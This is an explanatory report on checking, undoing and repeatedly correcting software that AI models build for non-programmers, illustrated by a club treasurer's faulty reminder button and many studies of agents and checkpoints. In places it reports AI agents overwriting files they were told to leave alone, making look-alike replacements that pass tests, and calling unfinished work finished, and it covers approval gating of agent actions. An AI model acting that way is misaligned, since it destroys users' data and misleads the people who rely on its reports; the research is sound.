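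The 23 silent failures in the earlier study give a better idea of FlowCheck's coverage. Its constraints could fully express only 11 of them. FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not whether the arithmetic is right, so a shop that charged 20% of the price instead of 80% could pass. It can't check timing or what outside services return, because that requires running the app. It also struggles with dragging and with elements that the app creates while it runs, so it can't fully check apps built with React or Vue, two popular frameworks.

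No end users have tested FlowCheck. Vir and colleagues plan a study, but it is not yet known whether people without programming experience can state useful constraints, understand a failed check, or think of the expectation that matters. FlowCheck would have caught the dropped scheduling rule, for instance, only if somebody had written a constraint for it before the later request.

An agent could write the constraints instead. When the researchers asked the models to do this for the Amazon-like shop, many constraints were invalid, often because of a wrong name or symbol. Only 34–44% of Claude's were valid. Still, writing constraints seemed to help the models find faults. Of the seven faults, Claude found six, up from five, DeepSeek found five, up from three, and Gemini found four, up from three. The models could see the code while writing the constraints, so the oracle problem may recur.

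Asking a model for a review takes almost no effort and can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a constraint for. In the same experiment, Claude and DeepSeek also found bugs outside FlowCheck's scope. A review is therefore a useful addition to a fixed check, but a report of "no bugs found" is weak evidence that there are none.

### Three invented members

The treasurer's faulty button would probably pass FlowCheck. The treasurer could state that pressing it must send emails and that the recipients must come from the payment records, and the button would meet both requirements even though its rule selects the wrong members. A few concrete cases can show this mistake better than a statement about where the data goes.

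Suppose the club's app makes up three members and asks the treasurer who should get a reminder. It then runs the button's actual code on them in a separate copy of the app, where the mail service records messages without sending them:

| Invented member | Has paid | Should get a reminder | Gets a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | In full | No | No |
| Ben | In part | Yes | **No** |
| Cleo | Nothing | Yes | Yes |

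The treasurer can see the fault from Ben's result without reading any code. Without Ben, the button would pass, so the choice of members matters. Hamidi and colleagues' results suggest having the model propose cases and the user supply the answers, though none of these studies tried that with end users.

The app should ask for the treasurer's answers before it shows what the button does. Otherwise the treasurer may accept a plausible result, as many people did with the flawed plans in the study by He and colleagues.

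Sometimes a test will reveal a case the treasurer hasn't decided. Suppose a fourth invented member, Dev, paid in full and then got a full refund. Dev's payments add up to zero, so the button sends a reminder. That would be right if the club had refunded a mistaken payment and Dev still owed the fee, but wrong if Dev had left the club. The treasurer's request didn't cover refunds, so somebody still needs to decide how the button should handle them.

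This test looks only at emails, so the app still needs the comparison of old and new versions to catch the re-sorted member list.

The app should save the invented members and the treasurer's answers, then repeat the test after every later change. If the treasurer asks next month for a friendlier message and the model also rewrites the rule for choosing recipients, Ben's result may differ from the saved answer and reveal the unrequested change. The treasurer would need to look only when a result differed.

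Sometimes the saved answer is out of date. If the club starts letting members pay in instalments, Ben may no longer need a reminder, and the treasurer can then change the answer from "yes" to "no" without changing the code.

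## Undoing a change

Some faults get past the preview and the tests, and the user then has to undo a change that is already in use. The user may want to return the program, its data and other services to their earlier state, and may also want nobody to have seen the result. For the treasurer, this would mean an app without the button, a member list in its old order, a mail service that has sent nothing, and members who haven't read a reminder. An undo command can usually restore the program and sometimes the data. It can rarely reverse changes in another company's service, and it can't change what people have already read.

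*Alas I am Undone*, an article about risk in interactive systems, points out that the purpose of undo is to help the user recover from an error, and that returning to a previous state is only the mechanism. An undo that removes the error but also deletes a morning's work may leave the user no better off.

The available methods differ in what they bring back:

| Method | What it restores | What it leaves or loses |
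|---|---|---|
| Linear undo | The state before the latest action, then the state before that, and so on | Removing an early mistake also removes everything done after it |
| Selective undo | The parts that one chosen action changed | May not work if later actions depend on that one |
| Version history | Any saved version of the program | Often leaves the data and outside effects as they are |
| Snapshot | Everything the system saved at one moment | Loses later changes to the saved parts and leaves the rest alone |
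| Switching a feature off | The program's behaviour without the feature | Leaves everything the feature has already done |
| Compensation | An acceptable substitute for the earlier state | Leaves the original effect, which still happened |

Switching a feature off is often the best first step, because it stops further damage and the user can switch the feature back on later. But it doesn't undo changes the feature has already made, so any messages that a faulty rule has archived stay archived.

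Compensation comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long job into a series of smaller transactions. If the job can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part it has already done. As *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains, the result may differ from what would have happened without the original transaction. For example, a travel program that can't get a flight might cancel the hotel it has booked but still have to pay a cancellation fee.

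### Taking out one change and keeping the rest

Most undo systems keep a history list, which records the user's actions in order. If the list is A B C D E, linear undo reverses E, then D, and so on. A user who wants to undo only B must also undo C, D and E. Berlage set out to remove this limitation in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*.

Prakash and Knister compare several ways of handling the list of past actions in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*. In some linear systems, a user who undoes E and D, does something new and redoes D can't get back to the original sequence without repeating steps by hand. A branching history avoids this by keeping both sequences, much as PISTA's branches do. The text editor Emacs adds each reversal to the end of the list as a new action, so the user can undo an undo and reach any earlier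 state. This is useful for customised software, because someone who goes back to last week's version may find it was worse.

Prakash and Knister built selective undo into a toolkit for group text editors so that people sharing a document could undo their own work without disturbing anyone else's. The undo feature selects actions by who performed them or where in the document they occurred.

Reversing an old action is hard because the document has changed since. Suppose one person inserts an x into "abcd" to make "abcxd", and another then adds a y at the front to make "yabcxd". The x was originally the fourth character, but deleting the fourth character now would remove the c. To undo the insertion, the system has to work out that the x is now the fifth character.

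Some actions also depend on each other. In another of their examples, one action doubles a circle's radius from 6 to 12 and the next sets it to 4. If a user undoes the doubling first, by halving the current radius, the circle shrinks to 2, a size it never had before. Undoing the second action then sets the radius to 12, whereas undoing the actions in the opposite order restores the original 6. Prakash and Knister's system checks for such dependencies and won't undo the earlier action until the user has undone the later one.

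Generated features can have the same problem. If a user asks for a newsletter page and then a filter on it, removing the page leaves the filter with nothing to work on. Dependencies are probably harder to detect in software than in text, since two features can be in separate files and still rely on the same data.

### Five classes of reversibility

It helps to know before an action whether anybody could undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the actions of AI agents, each with a suggested policy:

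| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent, within a stated boundary | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The system has recorded the earlier state, the agent can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
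| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the action changes access, credentials, availability or something physical | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without the user's authorisation |

Undoing a change exactly requires three things. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is undoing the change must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of a deleted file's contents could meet the first condition, but it wouldn't help someone who isn't allowed to put the file back.

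The classes describe how far someone can undo an action, not how much harm it does. A compensable action can still do serious damage before the compensation takes effect. The classes also assume that the tool works as requested.

The same action can be reversible in some circumstances and irreversible in others. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. The versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting. A fixed label of "reversible" or "irreversible" for closing a tab would therefore be wrong for some users.

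Waghmare and Sufi's labels are still drafts. They used AI to help classify 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 kept their draft label, 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo, and six moved to one that is easier to undo. Agreement was lowest for the restorable class, where the review confirmed only one of 31 labels. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who could restore the earlier state and whether outsiders had seen the change. Because Sufi is one of the paper's authors and had AI help, the review can't settle which labels are right. It suggests that an app shouldn't promise that an action "can be undone" without showing what it has saved and how it would restore the earlier state.

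The classes also didn't reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of agents doing harmless work. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action involved, their system would have paused that action every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data.

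### A snapshot can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when somebody edits a file after the agent does. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit: restoring a snapshot of the whole file, restoring it only if nobody had edited the file since, and doing a three-way merge. They tried each method in four situations with four versions of a text, for a total of 48 observations.

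An invented club notice with three paragraphs illustrates the difference. An agent wrongly changes the fee in the first paragraph. The club secretary doesn't notice and then updates the contact in the third.

| Paragraph | Before the agent | After the agent | Now | Whole snapshot gives | Three-way merge gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fee is $40. | The fee is $45. | The fee is $45. | The fee is $40. | The fee is $40. |
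| 2 | Pay by 1 March. | Pay by 1 March. | Pay by 1 March. | Pay by 1 March. | Pay by 1 March. |
| 3 | Ask Sam. | Ask Sam. | Ask Priya. | **Ask Sam.** | Ask Priya. |

Restoring the snapshot corrects the fee but also brings back the old contact. The merge compares the text before the agent's edit, the text just after it, and the current text. It restores the old version of paragraph 1 because only the agent changed it, and keeps the new version of paragraph 3 because only the secretary changed it. If the secretary had instead changed paragraph 1 to "The fee is $45, or $20 for students", both edits would affect the same line, and the merge would leave the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

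In the experiments, all three methods restored the file exactly when nobody had edited it since the agent. When someone had edited a separate paragraph, the snapshot erased that edit in all four versions of the text, while the merge removed only the agent's edit. The third, more cautious method detected that the file had changed and did nothing. When the later edit was to the same line, the snapshot erased it too, and the other two methods left the decision to a person. When the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, it blocked the agent from editing the file.

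These 48 observations are closer to a demonstration than to 48 independent tests, because the four texts differed only in their characters and line endings. They also don't cover edits made while the recovery was running. Even a clean merge can produce a text that makes no sense. If the secretary had added "Please bring $45 in cash" to the third paragraph, the merge would keep that sentence and restore the $40 fee above it.

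### Two exceptions in databases and version control

Undoing an agent's change to a database can destroy data added after the change. In one test, an agent created a table in SQLite, a common small database, and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but also destroyed the row. A check that only compared the database with that earlier state would have reported success.

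Even when nobody had added anything, the undo could be incomplete. If the agent's table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite also created an internal table to keep count, which remained after the undo removed the agent's table. An empty internal table will rarely matter to a user, but it is why the draft label for creating tables is "compensable" instead of "restorable".

A change to a single value was easier to undo safely. The researchers saved the old value and wrote it back only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. The undo worked even when somebody had changed a different row, and it left the newer value in place when somebody had changed the same row. An app for end users could use the same rule for payments, dates and settings.

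The other exception involves Git, the most widely used version-control program for code. A commit in Git is a saved version, and Waghmare and Sufi had labelled committing as restorable because a standard command undoes it. The command worked for an ordinary commit, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the files and not the markers that show a merge is in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Many coding products use Git behind an "undo" or "restore" button, and their users wouldn't know this could happen.

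### Replaying later work and delaying the email

Another way to keep later work when restoring a snapshot is to replay it. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built such a system for people who run mail servers. Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and it loses legitimate messages for a day. The administrator rewinds the whole server to a snapshot from before the mistake, repairs the filter, and replays everything that users and senders have done since. The lost messages then arrive.

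The system records what each user meant to do, such as deleting a particular message, and not just the resulting state of the mailbox, so after the repair it can carry out the same request on a server that behaves differently.

Replay can change things that people have already seen. For example, a message that someone read yesterday may now be missing because the repaired filter caught it. The system compensates by putting a note in that person's mailbox to explain the change and apologise. If a user deleted a message after reading it and replay changes that message, the system typically cancels the deletion and tells the user, because the decision to delete was based on the earlier version. Brown and Patterson expected people to accept such changes if they came with an explanation, since people already accept notices from virus filters that have removed a message.

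Brown and Patterson's system also delayed an effect that nobody could undo. When the server rejects a message, it normally sends the sender a final failure notice. Their version first sent a notice that it would keep trying, and typically waited four hours before giving up. If the rejection came from a faulty setting, the administrator could correct it within that time and the message would still arrive. Once the final notice had gone out, the system would not deliver the message during a replay, because the sender might have acted on the notice.

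Replay has to handle every kind of action it repeats, and the prototype needed about 25,000 lines of code, which is a lot to build for a small app. A delay before sending is much simpler, and many actions that affect other people can wait a few minutes.

### What product checkpoints leave out

AI app builders and coding agents often save checkpoints automatically, and users can return to one with a click. Their documentation shows that a checkpoint may cover much less than users would expect from the name.

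| Product | What a rollback restores | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Project files, settings and, in some cases by choice, the development database | The production database, which has a separate restore function |
| Claude Code | Files that the agent changed with its editing tools | Files that it changed by running system commands |
| Vybe | The app's code | Data in the database and the published version of the app |

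Replit's users have separate development and production databases. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback does not change the development database unless the user selects an extra option. But Replit's *Data recovery* describes this database as being restored with the code, so users should check what the screen offers before they confirm. If old code is restored without the matching data, it may not be able to read tables that newer code has reorganised.

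Replit keeps 7 days of history for the production database on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. That should be enough to recover from a deletion noticed the same afternoon, but a silent failure that has been corrupting records for five weeks would have started before the oldest available state. Restoring an earlier state may also remove legitimate records added since, as with any whole snapshot.

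Replit sensibly lets only people with edit access restore a database, but someone who notices a problem may not have permission to undo it.

Anthropic warns that a rewind in Claude Code can't undo file changes made by Bash commands, which are instructions to the operating system. The company's toolkit for developers also has gaps. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, the toolkit backs up a file before changing it with one of the editing tools, but it doesn't track edits by subagents, the helpers to which an agent can hand part of a task. The agent decides whether to edit a file directly, run a command or use a subagent, so an end user who looks only at the finished app can't tell which changes a rewind would undo.

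Smaller products have other gaps. Undoing a change in Vybe, an app builder, doesn't affect the published app until the user publishes it again, so customers can still encounter a fault that the owner thinks is gone. Checkpoints in the command-line version of the coding agent Kiro don't include files outside the working directory, and they exist only for the current session, so a user who finds a fault later would need another backup.

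### Six files that only seemed to come back

Little research on AI agents addresses how to recover when something goes wrong. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works, mostly on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 of them (6%) included any kind of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

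Even the figure of 27 combines three abilities: correcting what an agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues believe the last is the rarest. Their survey isn't a complete count of the field, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so they are unlikely to have found so little just because they weren't looking.

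In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running GPT-5.4 mini to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomy, and to make a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed to test whether the library would reject them, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images, a loss that would be easy to miss.

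The agent later made new malformed files to replace them. Their contents didn't match the originals, but the library rejected them as well, so anyone who tested only the library's behaviour would have thought the files were back. This was an experiment, so nobody lost anything of value, unlike in the Replit and PocketOS deletions. An agent's reconstruction of real records could look just as convincing, and the only sure way to check it is to compare it with a copy saved before the mistake.

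Zhuang and colleagues' system, AgentRewind, keeps such copies. Each time the agent makes a decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint containing the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's context, which is the text it works from, including earlier messages and results. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. AgentRewind restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

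In the Astropy task, the agent went back to the point before it made the catalogue, which restored the six original files and kept the repairs to the library. With the note's warning about the setting, it then met all ten requirements. Another version of the agent started over after every failure, which also restored the files but discarded the repairs each time. None of its 26 attempts succeeded.

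AgentRewind helped on other tasks too. On 82 long engineering assignments the researchers adapted from existing tests, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with AgentRewind and 62.2% when it could only continue from its current state. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks they left unchanged, from 78.7% to 83.1%. When they gave an agent another chance in 50 runs where it had failed repeatedly, it recovered in 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

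Restoring only part of the earlier state could be worse than restoring nothing. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the agent's context but left the files as they were, it succeeded on 43.9% of the 82 assignments, compared with 62.2% without rewinding. The agent was then working with files that didn't match its context. An app builder that restores the conversation and the code but not the database may create a similar mismatch, though Zhuang and colleagues didn't test that.

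AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't reverse a network request or anything another service has done. After each attempt, an automatic check also identified which requirement the agents had failed. An end user's agent may lack such a check, and without one it may not detect that it needs to go back.

### The list goes back, but the emails stay sent

The treasurer should switch off the reminder button before undoing anything, so that nobody presses it again in the meantime. The app can then easily restore the order of the member list from a snapshot from before it installed the button. It should restore only the order and add the two people who have joined the club since, because restoring the whole snapshot would delete them. If the treasurer has moved some names by hand since the snapshot, the app should ask which order to keep.

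The 15 reminder emails can't be recalled. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Most of the 15 members do owe the full fee, so their reminders need no correction. But if one member paid in cash at last night's meeting and the treasurer hadn't recorded it yet, that member should get a short apology. Sending the apology to all 15 would confuse the other 14, and it couldn't be recalled either.

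If the member has already paid a second time because of the reminder, the treasurer can refund the money. This compensates for the extra payment at a known cost, but the reminder cannot be undone because the member has read it.

A delay would have allowed a true undo for a while. If the app had held the emails for ten minutes and shown a "Cancel" button, the treasurer could have stopped them before anybody saw them.

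Restoring old data can also cause an app to send emails again. Ding and colleagues describe research in which an agent returns to a checkpoint and repeats a request whose effect can't be reversed. The club's app limits reminders to one a day, but if a rollback erases the record of today's mailing, pressing the button again could send the same 15 people a second email. The app should therefore keep its record of sent messages outside its snapshots.

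Before the treasurer confirms the undo, the app could describe the result: "This will restore the old order of the list and keep the two new members. It can't recall the 15 emails sent today."

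## Correcting a change over several rounds

The treasurer has the member list back in its old order but still has no working reminder button. The rule that picks the recipients has to change to cover all 40 people who owe money. The treasurer could edit the rule, ask the model to fix it, or discard the button and ask for a new one. These options differ in how likely they are to fix the fault and how much else they could break.

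### Five ways to correct a fault

| Correction | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit | The user can point to the faulty rule, value or element | The edit disappears if the system later regenerates the feature from an old description |
| Reprompting | The user can see what is wrong but not where the cause is | The model changes other parts or repeats the misunderstanding |
| Amending the description | The software matches its description, and the description is wrong | The regenerated code differs in other ways too |
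| Going back and trying again | The latest change broke something that worked | The new attempt makes the same mistake |
| Starting over | The fault keeps returning after corrections | Parts that worked are lost, and an ambiguous request is still ambiguous |

The description is whatever the system generates the software from, such as a list of requirements or a set of saved rules. *Where Did the Variability Go?* proposes keeping one description for each family of programs. To add or remove a feature, the user changes one line, and the model regenerates only the version of the program that the line affects. Past versions of the description record what the user decided. The regenerated code can contain new bugs, so the proposal includes tests after each regeneration.

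The smallest correction that could work is a sensible place to start. If a fault returns after the model has supposedly fixed it, the cause is probably still there, perhaps in an ambiguous request or an old instruction. If a fix breaks something else, restoring the version before it is usually safer than asking for another fix.

### Working features over repeated requests

The strongest evidence on repeated changes comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). They took 280 sequences of 20 changes each from the histories of 140 Python projects and turned each change into a written request. Ten current models implemented the requests in order, each building on its own earlier code. Every request started a new conversation, with no feedback on whether the model's previous work was right. Hidden tests checked the program after each request.

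On average, the models ended with a fully working program in 51% of the sequences, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 66.7%. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke something that had worked, usually a feature the same model had added.

Cuadron and Gupta compare the 51% with the 95% of requests that models complete when given one at a time. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because completing a whole sequence requires 20 successes. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests would complete all of them only 36% of the time.

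When a model had just got a request wrong without detecting the error, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request did on the developers' own code. The models eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. But when their earlier code had passed its tests, their success rate was less than four points below their rate on the developers' code. The main danger was therefore building on an undetected mistake, and Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each feature before requesting another that depends on it.

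These were Python projects with detailed technical requests. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) used requests closer to what an end user might ask for. They wrote ten successive requests for each of 32 web apps, describing what the app should do but not how to build it, and a browser agent tested the result after each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models averaged 0.58 on features from earlier requests, 0.55 on new features and 0.51 on tests that combined the two. In apps built by the weakest of the four models whose failures they examined, each page often kept its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on another. Pages also crashed more often as requests accumulated.

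Models seem to break earlier requirements more often by writing new code that conflicts with them than by forgetting them. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six older models write 542 small programs and then change each one seven times. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost behaviour that had been correct. The researchers classified 384 failures and attributed 55.7% to conflicts with earlier requirements and 21.1% to lost context. The most common conflict was a new check that rejected valid input. A later request also caused the scheduler that Vir and colleagues tested to lose its double-booking rule.

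By contrast, every app in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), which tested GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, eventually passed its checks, typically after one round of correction. A person checked those apps and described each fault to the agent, a step that Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment deliberately left out. Most of the faults that the corrections introduced came from fixes that spread across several components.

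### Code that gets harder to change

Code can also deteriorate while the features still work. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 models build 36 programs and repeatedly extend them. One of their measures, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. They first give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

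A function's complexity is roughly the number of separate routes through it, and its mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so the erosion is 160/200 = 0.8.

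Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 projects from public repositories. In one case, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds. Asking for cleaner code made the programs better at first but mostly didn't stop the decline.

An end user never sees this code but may notice that changes become slower and more expensive. The average cost of a round more than doubled from the start to the end of a project, though this may be partly because later rounds were harder. Orlanski and colleagues don't show that tangled code caused more failures. Cuadron and Gupta found that models built well on their own code once it had passed its tests, so unnoticed faults are probably a more urgent problem than tangled code for someone making a few dozen changes.

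### Telling the model what went wrong

Even a message saying only that verification failed helps models repair their changes. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta sent the model one such message after each failed request and allowed one repair. Models repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests with the message, compared with 8% to 30% at the next request without it. The share of sequences that ended in a working program rose from 51% to 59% on average. But the repairs also raised the share of sequences in which a working test broke by 3 to 9 percentage points.

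Repeating the complaint helped less each time. Two models had repaired 30% of their mistakes after one message and 54% to 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than three points. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of complaints without that detail. An end user can't name a failing test but can say what happened, as in "Ben has paid only part of the fee, and he didn't get a reminder." This is easy when the screen shows something wrong but harder when a button does nothing, because the user may have to look for an error message before they have anything useful to report.

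Users who aren't sure whether something is wrong can usually ask for a repair safely. When researchers rejected correct work at random, it still worked after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds.

Even a good report of a fault doesn't guarantee a complete repair. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models new requirements in stages and described any failures to the models. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within two corrections. When a model met the requirement being corrected, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Of the requirements that had been working, 11.4% failed a later check. A user who tests only the reported fault could therefore miss other unmet requirements and new failures.

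The same study gives some support for working in small steps. Models completed 40.3% of the projects when they received every requirement at once, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. In about three-quarters of the failed runs, the model had not tried the feature the way a user would, because it either skipped that check or tested some internal part instead.

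### When to stop repairing

A model that continues from faulty work tends to accept it. *SWE-Residual* (2026) compared agents that took over another agent's unfinished work with the same agents starting from clean code. In the takeovers that failed, the agents got only 10.4% to 20.1% of the initially failing tests to pass, though they broke almost none of the passing ones. One agent took over an encryption package after its predecessor had overlooked a file that needed changing. It overlooked the same file and reported the package as finished. When it started from clean code, the same agent changed the file and passed all 11 tests that the inherited version failed.

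*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar effect in small models. When a model saw its own failed program, 33% to 68% of its new attempts were nearly identical to the previous one, compared with 2% to 14% when it started from scratch. Seeing the failed program did less harm in the larger of these models, so the effect on current leading models may be small.

When starting over in a new chat, the user has to remove the faulty code, correct the request, or both. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, restarting on the same faulty code without saying that anything was wrong did not help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends restarting from the current specification once further corrections no longer change the model's interpretation. It warns that a restart based on an inaccurate summary produces "a cleaner version of the same error".

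Going back one version is often enough. Ma and colleagues tested a system that reran the earlier tests after each change. If the change had broken something, the system restored the last working version and gave the model one more attempt at the request. With DeepSeek-V3, this raised the average share of tests passed at the end from 75.8% to 87.9%. It was the only method they tried that helped all six models consistently. Reminding the model of every earlier requirement was less reliable. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because the same tests were used to decide when to go back and to score the final program.

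*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that repeated debugging quickly became less effective, though the rate of decline varied by model. No study gives a fixed number of attempts after which a user should stop, but two or three failed corrections seem a reasonable limit for an end user. Saving the current version before starting over lets the user return to it if the new one turns out worse.

### Changing one value in a shared description

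In an ordinary chat, the model has to work out from a growing conversation which earlier decisions still apply. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, built a system that keeps those decisions in a structured description. They derived its four levels from 907 pieces of advice and example prompts published by six interface generators:

| Level | What it describes | Example for a music app |
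|---|---|---|
| Product | What the product is, who it is for and its goal | Effortless, personalised listening |
| Design system | Style, colours, typography, mood and tone | Dark background, energetic mood |
| Feature | What a screen does, what it contains and how it arranges the content | A home screen with rows of recommendations |
| Component | The type, content, state and behaviour of one element | An album card with a play button that appears on hover |

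The user can fill in the fields or type a request that GPT-5 sorts into them. After the system generates the screen, GPT-5 can examine the code and a screenshot to list the decisions the model made, including those the user never mentioned. The system also marks conflicting values and fields that still need a value.

When the user changes a value, the system compares the old and new descriptions. It then sends the model the exact change, such as a button's corner radius going from 8 to 4, along with the existing code and an instruction to preserve the rest. This should limit drift, the gradual loss of earlier decisions over repeated changes, because the model doesn't have to infer the change and can copy the rest from the existing code. But the model still rewrites the whole component, so other parts can change despite the instruction. Park and colleagues call this approach a partial mitigation.

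Fourteen practitioners used this system and a chat interface, in varying order. Both used the same model to generate the screens. Participants made at least three rounds of changes per task, then rated both systems from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Chat | Structured description |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing what they wanted | 4.64 | 5.93 |
| System reflected their intent | 4.36 | 5.79 |
| Help in thinking the task through | 3.93 | 6.14 |
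| Understanding the output | 3.86 | 5.93 |
| Transparency | 3.79 | 5.64 |
| Control | 3.86 | 5.64 |
| Collaboration | 4.43 | 6.00 |
| Ease of making changes | 3.71 | 6.00 |
| Changes came out as requested | 4.21 | 5.57 |
| Result matched their goal | 4.86 | 5.64 |

All ten differences were statistically significant, but the last was the smallest and only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.045), so with ten comparisons it could easily be due to chance. Participants felt much more able to make changes, but the evidence that they thought the result was better is weaker.

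Five people described unwanted side effects in the chat version. One had asked for a change to the top section, and the model "randomly changed the button colors at the bottom too". Nine said the structured description helped them confine a change to one part. Three still wanted a list of exactly what had changed and why, and a simple way to return to earlier versions. These requests suggest that users still need to check and undo the model's work even when they can give it better instructions.

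The study offers limited evidence about end users because its participants were eight designers, three software engineers and three product managers, with an average of four years' experience. Three of them still had trouble telling some categories apart, such as "design style" and "visual mood", and an end user might find the form even harder. Park and colleagues didn't measure the generated screens, so they can't say how many unrequested changes each system made. Participants got the form, the analysis and the targeted changes together, so any one of these might explain the ratings.

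The tasks involved single screens, where people can see most side effects. A useful field for a reminder button would be something like "Who gets an email: members who have paid nothing". The treasurer could correct that without knowing any design terms, but nobody has tested whether such fields work for rules about data.

### Standing instructions that contradict each other

Many systems save instructions that apply to all later requests. Coding agents read files of project rules, and chat assistants keep memories of a user's preferences. Users don't have to repeat these instructions, but the saved versions can become outdated or contradict each other. Some tools add each new instruction to the end of the list and leave the old ones in place.

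Suppose the treasurer once asked for a chart of paid-up members and told the app to "count anyone who has made a payment". If the app saved this as a general rule, it might apply the rule to the reminder button months later. The treasurer could correct the button repeatedly and see the fault return each time the model read the old instruction. A recurring fault is a good reason to check the saved instructions.

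*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding such contradictions. When the user adds an instruction, the tool highlights any items in the existing list that may conflict with it and explains why. The user can check for conflicts before anything changes, or ask for proposed revisions straight away. Either way, the user reviews the conflicts and approves the revisions.

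Twelve people, all familiar with generative AI, used this tool and OpenAI's ChatGPT Canvas, a document editor with an AI assistant. They worked on two lists of 30 items, one a plan for a game set on Mars and the other an assistant's memories about a user seeking financial advice. Each task involved adding three new pieces of information.

| Per task | Semantic Commit | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that participants triggered one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |
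| All edits | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |

Nobody scored the finished lists, so we can't tell from the study whether more edits meant better results. People did not complete significantly more tasks with either tool. The number of deliberate edits partly reflects the design of Semantic Commit, which required people to approve changes individually, while Canvas could make many at once. Participants reported more control with Semantic Commit, and although they spent more time using it, their ratings of mental demand and effort after each task were no higher.

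Six of the twelve participants always checked for conflicts before changing anything, so Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest that other AI tools show what a change will affect before making it. This seems sensible even without proof that it improves results, because a contradictory instruction can affect every later feature.

A conflict checker can also give false reassurance. In 18 cases, Canvas failed to find any conflicts, and in nine the participant accepted the result without looking further. With Semantic Commit, five people skipped parts of the list that the tool hadn't highlighted. Its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer conflicts. In their benchmark, it found 1.6 times as large a share of the real conflicts as a method that gave the model the whole list, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct.

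### One rule, three members and the order of the list

The treasurer knows exactly what is wrong with the button, so a local edit fits best. The app can show the rule as "Email members whose payments add up to zero", and the treasurer can change it to "Email members who have paid less than the full fee". If the treasurer asked the model for a new button instead, it might also change the message, the layout or the member list.

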